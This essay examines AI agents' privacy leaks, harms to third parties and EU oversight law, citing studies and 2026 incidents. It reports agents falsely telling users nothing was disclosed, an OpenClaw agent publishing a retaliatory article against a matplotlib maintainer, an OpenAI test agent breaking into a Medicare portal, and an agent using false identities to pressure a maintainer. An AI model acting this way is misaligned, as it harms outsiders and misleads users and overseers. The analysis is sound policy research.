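*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 participants to imagine training a future personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which app, for tasks in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Some participants allowed more than the task required, and others withheld data that it did require. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that people would share information such as their location with one app but not another, and that participants all gave the same answer to only a few requests. A single default setting would therefore suit few people.

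People made these decisions about an imaginary assistant, and they may be less careful when a real one is ready to start. Studies with working agents tend to be smaller. *PrivWeb* (2025), which tested a privacy tool for web agents, had 14 participants, too few to show how people in general behave.

### Approving a message that reveals too much

One possible safeguard is to ask the user to check a message before the agent sends it. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested this with 300 people. Each participant received one of six situations with invented background data, such as a message from their mother asking how work was going. They wrote a reply, then read one written by an agent and chose the one they preferred, or said that both were good. The agent's reply always revealed something it shouldn't have, such as confidential company information in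 the reply to the mother.

The researchers mentioned privacy only afterwards, when they listed the sensitive items in the agent's reply and asked participants how harmful it would be to reveal each one. They could then judge each choice by the participant's own standard.

The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in participants' own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's reply had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's. In total, 48% either preferred the agent's reply or thought both were good. They were mostly judging tone and wording. Only 28.3% chose their own, safer draft and gave privacy as a reason, while others chose their own because they thought it sounded more personal.

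The secrets were invented, so participants had less reason to protect them than they would their own. The researchers also picked cases in which the agent had revealed every sensitive item, and used models that are now old, so the study doesn't measure how often agents do this. It shows that people can approve a disclosure they would call harmful, because they are checking for something else. This is the same kind of overreliance as accepting an agent's analysis because the steps look sensible.

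### Disclosures the user never sees

A browser agent may reveal information without writing a message. *SPILLage* (2026) gave three commercial browser agents ten shopping tasks along with a lot of personal background. Perplexity's Comet sometimes pasted large parts of the conversation, including a history of trauma, medication and the name of an employer, into a shop's search box. ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's agent used short queries such as "glucose test strips bulk". Ten tasks are too few to rank the products, but they show that the problem is avoidable. Some disclosure is still unavoidable, because even a short search for test strips hints at diabetes.

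An agent's choices can also give information away. Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading a user's protected data on another, but an agent that visits both carries what it has learned between them. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that read about the user's affiliation, such as union membership, on one site and then had to complete a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose it, and the task didn't require it. In 90.3% of sessions, the agents chose the route through the second site that matched the affiliation, such as the one for union members. The site's access log records that choice, so the site's owner can work out the affiliation even though the agent never stated it.

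In 18.1% of sessions, the agents had noted in their memory that they must not share the information, but they still revealed it in more than half of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's closing message told the user that it had disclosed nothing, so a user who relied on that message would have no reason to look further.

### Limiting access to the task

The surest way to stop an agent from revealing something is to keep the agent from reading it. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. In the union example, an agent that had never opened the first site could not have revealed the membership, regardless of which instructions it followed. The traveller could forward the message with her conference dates to the agent instead of connecting her mailbox.

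Wu and colleagues explain why ordinary permission systems make this difficult for agents. A phone app can ask for everything it needs when the user installs it, but an agent often finds out what it needs only while working. If it asks each time, the user faces a stream of requests and pays less attention to them, as happens in Claude Code. Wu and colleagues propose a separate program that predicts the user's answer from her earlier decisions and those of similar people. It runs outside the agent's language model, so the model can't bypass it.

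Their program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when it answered only the cases in which it had high confidence. With no record of the user's earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. These figures are less reassuring for a task that needs several pieces of data. If a task involves ten decisions and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.851¹⁰ ≈ 20%, or 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 56% at the higher accuracy.

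Some of the errors would only withhold harmless data and delay the task, but others would irreversibly release information the user wanted to keep private. It would be sensible to let such a program decide whether to share a seat preference, but to have it ask the user about medical records however confident its prediction is. People also judge some of these permissions badly, so a program that copies their decisions may copy their mistakes.

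### Deleting memory and warning the user

Akbulut and colleagues recommend that personalised assistants let users find and delete what they have shared, but they didn't test this. Deleting a remark would stop an assistant from using it in later conversations only if everything derived from the remark were deleted too. In the memory condition, for instance, the chatbot worked from a summary of earlier sessions, so deleting the original message would have left its content in the summary. Deletion also can't take back information that an agent has already given to someone else, for example by typing it into a shop's search box.

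A warning could come earlier, at the moment of disclosure. Zhan and colleagues suggest software that alerts people to what they are sharing, or stops them from sending it, but they tested neither idea. They point out that such software would have to determine whether a disclosure suits the context, and a reciprocal chatbot makes confiding seem appropriate. Their results also suggest that awareness of the risk has a limited effect. People who used the direct chatbots recognised the risk and still disclosed the most, though many protected themselves by giving false or incomplete answers.

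An agent has to show the warning when it is about to pass information on, because the user isn't typing anything. The last part of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues resembled such a warning. It named each sensitive item, who would receive it and whose privacy was at stake. Participants could then identify disclosures they considered harmful, including some they had just approved. They weren't asked to choose again, so we don't know whether they would have changed the message. A warning this specific, such as "this reply tells your mother about your company's confidential strategy", gives the user more to judge than a general request for approval. But if it appeared on every message, users would probably learn to dismiss it.

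## People affected by an agent they did not deploy

Warnings, permission prompts and stop buttons appear only on the user's screen, so they don't help the other people an agent affects. Two cases from 2026 show how hard it can be for these people to get a problem fixed. In one, a software developer learned of the harm almost at once but couldn't find out who was responsible. In the other, the agent belonged to OpenAI, but the government agency it had affected heard nothing for 84 days.

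### The matplotlib article

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he closed a pull request from an agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software Summer Yue had used for her email. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January, ten days before the incident.

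The closure was routine. To limit the work for its volunteers, the project requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that this task was open only to people. It was a "good first issue", a small job meant to introduce beginners to the project. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing the job than he would have spent doing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

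After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent replied in its discussion thread with a link to an article on the agent's own blog that accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) noted at the time. Shambaugh was almost certain to see the link because he had just closed the request.

Nobody has established how much of this the agent did unprompted. Shambaugh thinks software obviously wrote and posted the text, but he gives two possible explanations. The operator, who set up the agent, may have told it to write the article or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour may have developed from the agent's "soul" document, a file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and that both the operator and the agent can edit. The default version includes instructions to have opinions and to "be resourceful before asking". An agent with those instructions might produce an indignant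 article when someone rejects its code.

Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the operator ordered the attack or failed to supervise the agent, because either way one person could use a hundred agents to harass thousands of people without being traced. A reader objected in the comments that it matters a great deal, since people can pass off deliberate harassment as a malfunction. The reader has a point about blame, because ordering an attack is worse. But Shambaugh had to find the operator in either case to get a correction from the person responsible.

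### Asking for a correction

Nobody claimed the agent at first, but its operator later came forward anonymously. In a later post, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh reports that the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. bb88 quotes the operator's statement, "I'm not going to tell you who I am," in *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*.

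Shambaugh therefore received an explanation, but from someone he couldn't question or hold to it. The agent also apologised, according to Matt in *Misaligned PRs*. But an agent's apology doesn't commit its operator to anything, and it may not reach people who have already read the article. Shambaugh estimated, without a systematic count, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog.

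Shambaugh had more success contesting a second false publication a few days later, when the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations he had never written. He suspects that its reporters used a chatbot that made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI software. After he publicly asked for a correction, Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. AI had produced false material in both cases, but Ars Technica had a reputation to protect and editors who could withdraw the article.

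### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site provides aggregated statistics, mostly to researchers. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on government emails and text messages, notes that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

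OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

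| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |

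The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age dates the breach to 19 June because it was already early morning in Australia.

Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed earlier runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then knew about the breach for 30 days before it emailed the Australian government. It used an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later.

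OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited to inform people because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

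The delay mattered, even though the agent had done little damage, because the flaw remained open to anyone else who found it until the agency took the portal offline. OpenAI knew about the flaw for 30 days before the agency, which could have closed it, learned of it.

### No notice

People can't challenge an action they don't know about. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

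Shambaugh learned of the attack immediately because the agent made it in public, but he might never learn of its later effects. jmason.ie (2026) quotes him reasoning that a person who found the article by searching for his name might ask him about it or read the GitHub discussion, and wondering what another agent would do. If an employer's agent found the article and dropped his job application because of it, he would see only a rejection.

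Harms of this kind are probably also missing from research on incidents. The collection that Wang and colleagues studied, for example, can't include harm that nobody noticed or reported.

An institution that has been told about an incident may also delay telling the people who depend on it. The public learned of the Medicare breach two weeks after OpenAI's email. During that time, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. The agency had reason to investigate first, and the delay does not appear to have harmed any patient. But if the agent had copied medical records, patients could not have protected themselves during those two weeks.

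Australia may make such reports compulsory. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendation doesn't yet oblige anyone to report anything. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

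A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 48 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to report it by 13 August, 28 days earlier than it did but still 56 days after the breach. Reducing the rest of the delay requires companies to notice sooner what their agents are doing. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that this allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

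### No identifiable person responsible

Services Australia knew whose agent had entered its portal because OpenAI told it. Shambaugh had only an account name, which may reveal nothing about who controls the account. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a test in which an agent used false identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, who refused. A maintainer can refuse a request without knowing who is behind it, but someone who wants a correction or compensation needs a real person or company to ask. False identities can also make one operator look like several independent people.

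Companies that supply the models may not be able to identify the operator either. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Even if Shambaugh had guessed correctly which model wrote the article, its provider might have had records of only a small part of the agent's activity.

When the operator is known, as in the Medicare case, an affected party can demand an explanation, and a court or regulator can enforce duties such as reporting or, where the law provides for it, human review. Otherwise, the affected party has to rely on intermediaries. GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its blog, so it could have removed the article. But readers still wouldn't have known that the accusation was unfair, and Shambaugh still wouldn't have known who was responsible. An identifier linking the agent to its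 operator could have helped him find out, but only if someone had required it before the incident.

Knowing the operator doesn't settle who is legally responsible. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that offences such as unauthorised access to data are hard to apply to agents. An agent isn't a legal person and can't have intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had any required intent or knowledge. Hattie thinks this would be very difficult if the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen.

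The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on this. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, he didn't answer directly.

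The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence to deal with the problem of intent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor could then examine the company's precautions instead of trying to prove that it knew what the agent would do. The offence would suit a case like the Medicare breach, in which one company both developed the model and ran the agent. It would be less useful against someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who set up an agent with other companies' models and stayed anonymous.

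### No access to the trace

An affected party also needs evidence of what the agent did, and the operator usually holds most of it. The week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations. None of them could have searched those records themselves, so they depend on OpenAI to find the incidents and describe them accurately.

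Services Australia could check part of OpenAI's account by comparing the company's email with its own server logs to see whether the agent had done anything else there. OpenAI also offered to provide supporting evidence. But the logs record only what happened on that server, so they don't show what OpenAI had asked the agent to do or what the agent had tried elsewhere.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in an early government statement in September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". According to the magazine's later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal. Someone who saw only the institute's part of the run could have missed its connection to the Medicare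 portal.

Shambaugh initially had even less information. He could read the agent's public posts and comments, and he asked whether someone could plot its GitHub activity by time of day for clues about how it operated. The plot might suggest that a person was awake and involved, but it can't show what that person told the agent.

The operator could share more, but an anonymous operator can choose what to leave out. Even an accurate copy of the soul document could mislead, because the agent could rewrite the file. To know which instructions the agent had when it wrote the article, Shambaugh would need a version saved at that time, along with the messages the operator had sent.

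## European law on human review and oversight

People in the European Union have some legal rights when software makes decisions about them, even if they never used the software. Uber drivers tested these rights in court in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. The software was not an AI agent, but the courts had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated, and the same question arises for agents.

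### Four drivers and a fraud team

Four drivers challenged Uber under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions made by software alone. Uber had sent each driver a message saying that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

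Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and employees on a risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider facts besides the software's findings, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as proof of "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains.

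On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had described a procedure but hadn't explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found no examples or figures of drivers whom the Kraków team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The trade publication TaxiPoint reports that Uber also didn't make the reviewers' qualifications clear. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

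The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber lost because it couldn't show that the reviewers' work made a difference. The court did not find that they had misjudged anyone or had never opened the files. Figures on how often reviewers cleared a driver might have helped. If they clear 300 of every 1,000 drivers the software flags, they are evidently not just confirming what it reports. Clearing only 5 would be ambiguous, like a high approval rate for permission prompts, because the software may simply be accurate.

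An interview is also imperfect evidence, since a reviewer may have made up her mind before she listens to the driver. But it gives her information the software didn't have, such as a road closure that explains a suspicious detour.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The drivers relied on Article 22, which applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The Court of Appeal found that the cases of the three successful drivers met all these conditions.

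| Condition | How it applied to the three drivers |
|---|---|
| A decision about a person | Uber closed the driver's account |
| Based solely on automated processing | Software assessed the driver's reliability and behaviour, and Uber didn't show that its employees influenced the outcome |
| Legal or similarly significant effects | Uber ended the contract, and the driver lost the income |

Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

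Many of an agent's actions fall outside Article 22 because their effects aren't significant enough. If an agent cancels a colleague's hotel room, she would probably struggle to show an effect comparable to losing her livelihood. A job applicant rejected by an employer's agent has a much stronger case.

The word "solely" could let companies avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. Guidelines from European privacy authorities are meant to prevent this. Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a scholarly note on the Amsterdam rulings.

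### Suspensions with nobody involved

The Amsterdam case concerned permanent closures that employees had at least nominally reviewed. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that it found had involved no person. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French privacy regulator CNIL, the decisions were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings.

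The software could suspend a driver for what looked like an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or for accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent closures (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It called the fine disproportionate because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021, and said it would appeal.

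The fine equals 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). It followed a 2020 complaint by French drivers and covers conduct between 2018 and 2022 that Uber says it ended years ago. The decision came six years after the complaint, too late to help a driver who had lost a week's income to a mistaken suspension, but the Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

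If the decision survives the appeal, it will matter for AI agents because they often act before a person reviews the result. Offering a review after a suspension doesn't involve a person in the decision to suspend, and the driver earns nothing while waiting.

### Scores that settle the outcome

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds national courts, considered a different form of human involvement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

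The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had little protection. The bank could have said that an employee made the decision, and it couldn't have explained the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

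The same reasoning could apply to agents that make recommendations. Suppose an employer uses an agent that searches the web for information on each job applicant and scores them from 0 to 100. A manager makes the final choice but rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60. The score may then count as an automated decision under Article 22, even though the manager formally rejects the applicants. The court didn't say how often a person must follow a score before she "draws strongly" on it. If the manager read the low scorers' applications and rejected two thirds of them, it would be much less clear whether the score counted as a decision.

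### A right to an explanation

Rejected applicants also need to know why they were rejected. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and courts have gradually clarified what this requires. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola, a competitor of Uber, to explain the logic behind one of its automated decisions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right.

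The Court of Appeal went further in April 2023, when it ruled on three cases together. Besides the closed accounts, the cases concerned requests from other Uber drivers and from Ola drivers for information about how software matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court granted most of the requests. It required the companies to disclose which factors their software uses and, in general terms, how much weight each carries. The explanation must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

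Both companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that it would help people evade its fraud checks. The court replied that they could disclose some of the information and withhold the rest, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

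In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data in a form the customer can understand, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or privacy authority, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

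The court suggested that an agency could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The job applicant might be told, "You scored 52. Without the article that accuses you of prejudice, you would have scored 71." She would then know what to contest, and if the article is false, she could try to prove that.

An explanation like this is harder to produce for an agent built on a language model than for a credit score with fixed weights. The employer could run the agent again without the article, but the score might change because the agent searched different pages. The employer would have to run both versions several times to separate the article's effect from chance. Asking the agent why it chose 52 is easier but less reliable, since a model's account of its own steps can be wrong.

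Metikoš objects that the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made entirely by software. The court thought the Dutch text of Article 15 could include partly automated decisions, but relied on the English and French versions to exclude them. Metikoš argues that those versions can also be read broadly, and notes that the Austrian privacy authority granted a request about a partly automated decision in 2020. The SCHUFA judgment later reduced the problem, because a score can now count as a decision even when a person acts on it. But applicants may still have no right to an explanation under the GDPR if a reviewer gives some weight to the software and some to other evidence.

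### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted stricter rules for companies such as Uber. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers decisions that automated systems make or support, so a platform can't avoid its duties by adding a person to the process.

Article 10 of the Directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their systems' decisions affect workers, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee these systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline those people for doing so. This protection matters because a reviewer who has to justify every disagreement with the software will find it safer to agree.

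The same article requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. That would rule out even the brief automated suspensions that Uber defended. The drawback is that when software detects a real fraud at night, the platform can no longer block the account unless someone is on duty to decide.

Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of a decision and speak to a contact person with the authority to deal with the matter. If the platform suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension or closure takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

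These duties reach workers only through national laws, which member states have to adopt by 2 December 2026. In mid-August, Szabová described progress across the EU as slow (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Czech government had published a draft but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. In May, the German government was still drafting its law and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Under that plan, the rules would not cover a warehouse worker in Germany whose shifts are assigned by an agent.

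Governments also have a lot of discretion over how to apply the Directive. *A window of opportunity at risk* finds that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to the legal question of who counts as an employee.

Drivers are trying to extend Article 22. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch class action documented by Rechtspraak, a foundation claims that Uber breaks the law when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement. The foundation argues that the system directly determines what drivers can earn, although a single low fare rarely matters much.

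### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The GDPR and the Directive address decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies build AI systems. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. For example, an employer who buys a hiring agent is a deployer, and the company that sells it is the provider.

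Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so a more autonomous agent needs stronger measures. The provider builds some of these measures into the product and can leave others to the deployer.

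The article then lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The overseer must **understand the system's abilities and limits** and be able to monitor it and to detect and deal with unexpected behaviour. The hiring agent's overseer would need to know, for example, that it sometimes confuses applicants with the same name. The provider can tell her about the failures it has found, but an agent that chooses its own steps will also fail in ways nobody has seen.

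The Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and it names the bias explicitly, which is unusual for a law. But a person can know about the bias and still be subject to it, just as participants in the silent-defect experiment missed most of the defects despite a warning about the tests.

The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 52 could be a percentage, a rank or a rough estimate that could change if the system ran again. The provider has to supply what the overseer needs to tell which it is, including any suitable interpretation tools.

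The manager must be able to **disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system at all in a particular case. This clause works better for recommendations than for actions. The manager can ignore the agent's score, but if the agent has already emailed the rejection, she can only write again, and by then the applicant may have accepted another job.

**Intervene or stop the system.** The Act mentions a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Summer Yue's messages to her agent show why a stop button has to do more than send the model a request. If someone stops the hiring agent after it has rejected 200 of 400 applicants, reaching a safe state also requires the employer to find out which applicants it rejected and put those rejections on hold.

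For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Uber's fraud team also required two people to agree, but the court was not satisfied. A second reviewer helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. If each missed 80% of the errors independently, together they would miss 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. But they could miss nearly as many as one reviewer alone if both read the same short summary and found it plausible.

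### The overseer's position and the applicant's rights

A well-designed interface is of little use if an overseer's employer won't let her disagree with the system, so Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. If a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell them.

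The Act doesn't say how much time an overseer needs. If a trained recruiter with full authority reviews 400 scores in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each applicant, less than it takes to read an ordinary application. Even if her employer documented her qualifications perfectly, she would still depend on the agent for most of what she knows about each applicant.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by most kinds of high-risk system a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. When Metikoš wrote in 2023, the European Commission's draft of the Act contained no such right. The final version fills part of the gap he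 identified, because the right applies even if a person was also involved in the decision.

The three laws give an affected person quite different rights:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Made solely by software, with significant effects | An explanation and, where the law allows such a decision under a contract or by consent, human intervention and a way to contest it |
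| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | About platform workers, taken or supported by software | An explanation, a contact person, and a review that can lead to correction or compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of most high-risk systems, with significant effects | An explanation |

Under the AI Act, a rejected job applicant can complain to a public authority, but the Act gives her no right to have the employer reconsider. If a recruiter actually made the decision with an AI agent's help, she may learn why she was rejected and still have nobody who must hear her objection, unless another law, such as one against discrimination, gives her a claim.

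### Which agents count as high-risk

The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, not on how independently it acts. One group is AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a machine or medical device, or is itself such a product, where the product needs an outside safety assessment. The other group covers listed uses in areas such as recruiting and managing workers, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

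An agent that screens applicants or decides who receives a benefit is therefore normally high-risk, while one that books flights, edits code or sorts email normally isn't, even if it can delete a company's database. Some systems in the listed areas are exempt because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting applications to a common format, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

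General-purpose agents don't fit easily into this scheme, because the same product can book a trip and rank job applicants. A company takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An office manager who asks an agent to "pick the best five of these CVs" may not realise that this could make her employer responsible for documentation, testing and oversight design.

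None of the agents in the incidents described earlier would clearly have qualified. Yue used her agent for private email, and the Act excludes purely personal use from a deployer's duties. MJ Rathbun contributed code and published an article, and neither activity is on the list. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal during an internal test, and the Act largely exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

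The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR, and there will be no rulings to show how strictly courts apply Article 14.

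### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules of this kind rest on an untested assumption that people can do what the rules ask of them. He examined 41 policies from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, all of which make this assumption. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some leave the final decision to an official, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful.

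Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the law requires. They sometimes rely too much on an algorithm's advice and sometimes too little, and explanations don't reliably help. Stricter wording can't solve this, because requiring an official to exercise independent judgement doesn't give her a better way to detect errors.

His second objection is that such rules can do harm. A government may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected, because having an official oversee it makes it seem safe. When the system fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official for not correcting it, which puts her in the moral crumple zone.

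Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

An employer could gather the evidence by mixing 200 wrong rejections into its recruiters' normal work and counting how many they catch. If they caught 120, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Anthropic's test with planted commands shows that companies can measure oversight like this on a much larger scale.

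Such a test would measure only the errors that someone thought to plant, and a new version of the agent may make different ones. It would also take time, which a large agency can spare more easily than a small town. Green wrote about government algorithms before the current agents existed. Democratic approval makes less sense for a private company's hiring system than for a public benefits office, but his demand for evidence applies to both.

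The AI Act requires public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that assess credit, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe their oversight measures, but they don't have to wait for public approval or test whether their overseers catch errors.

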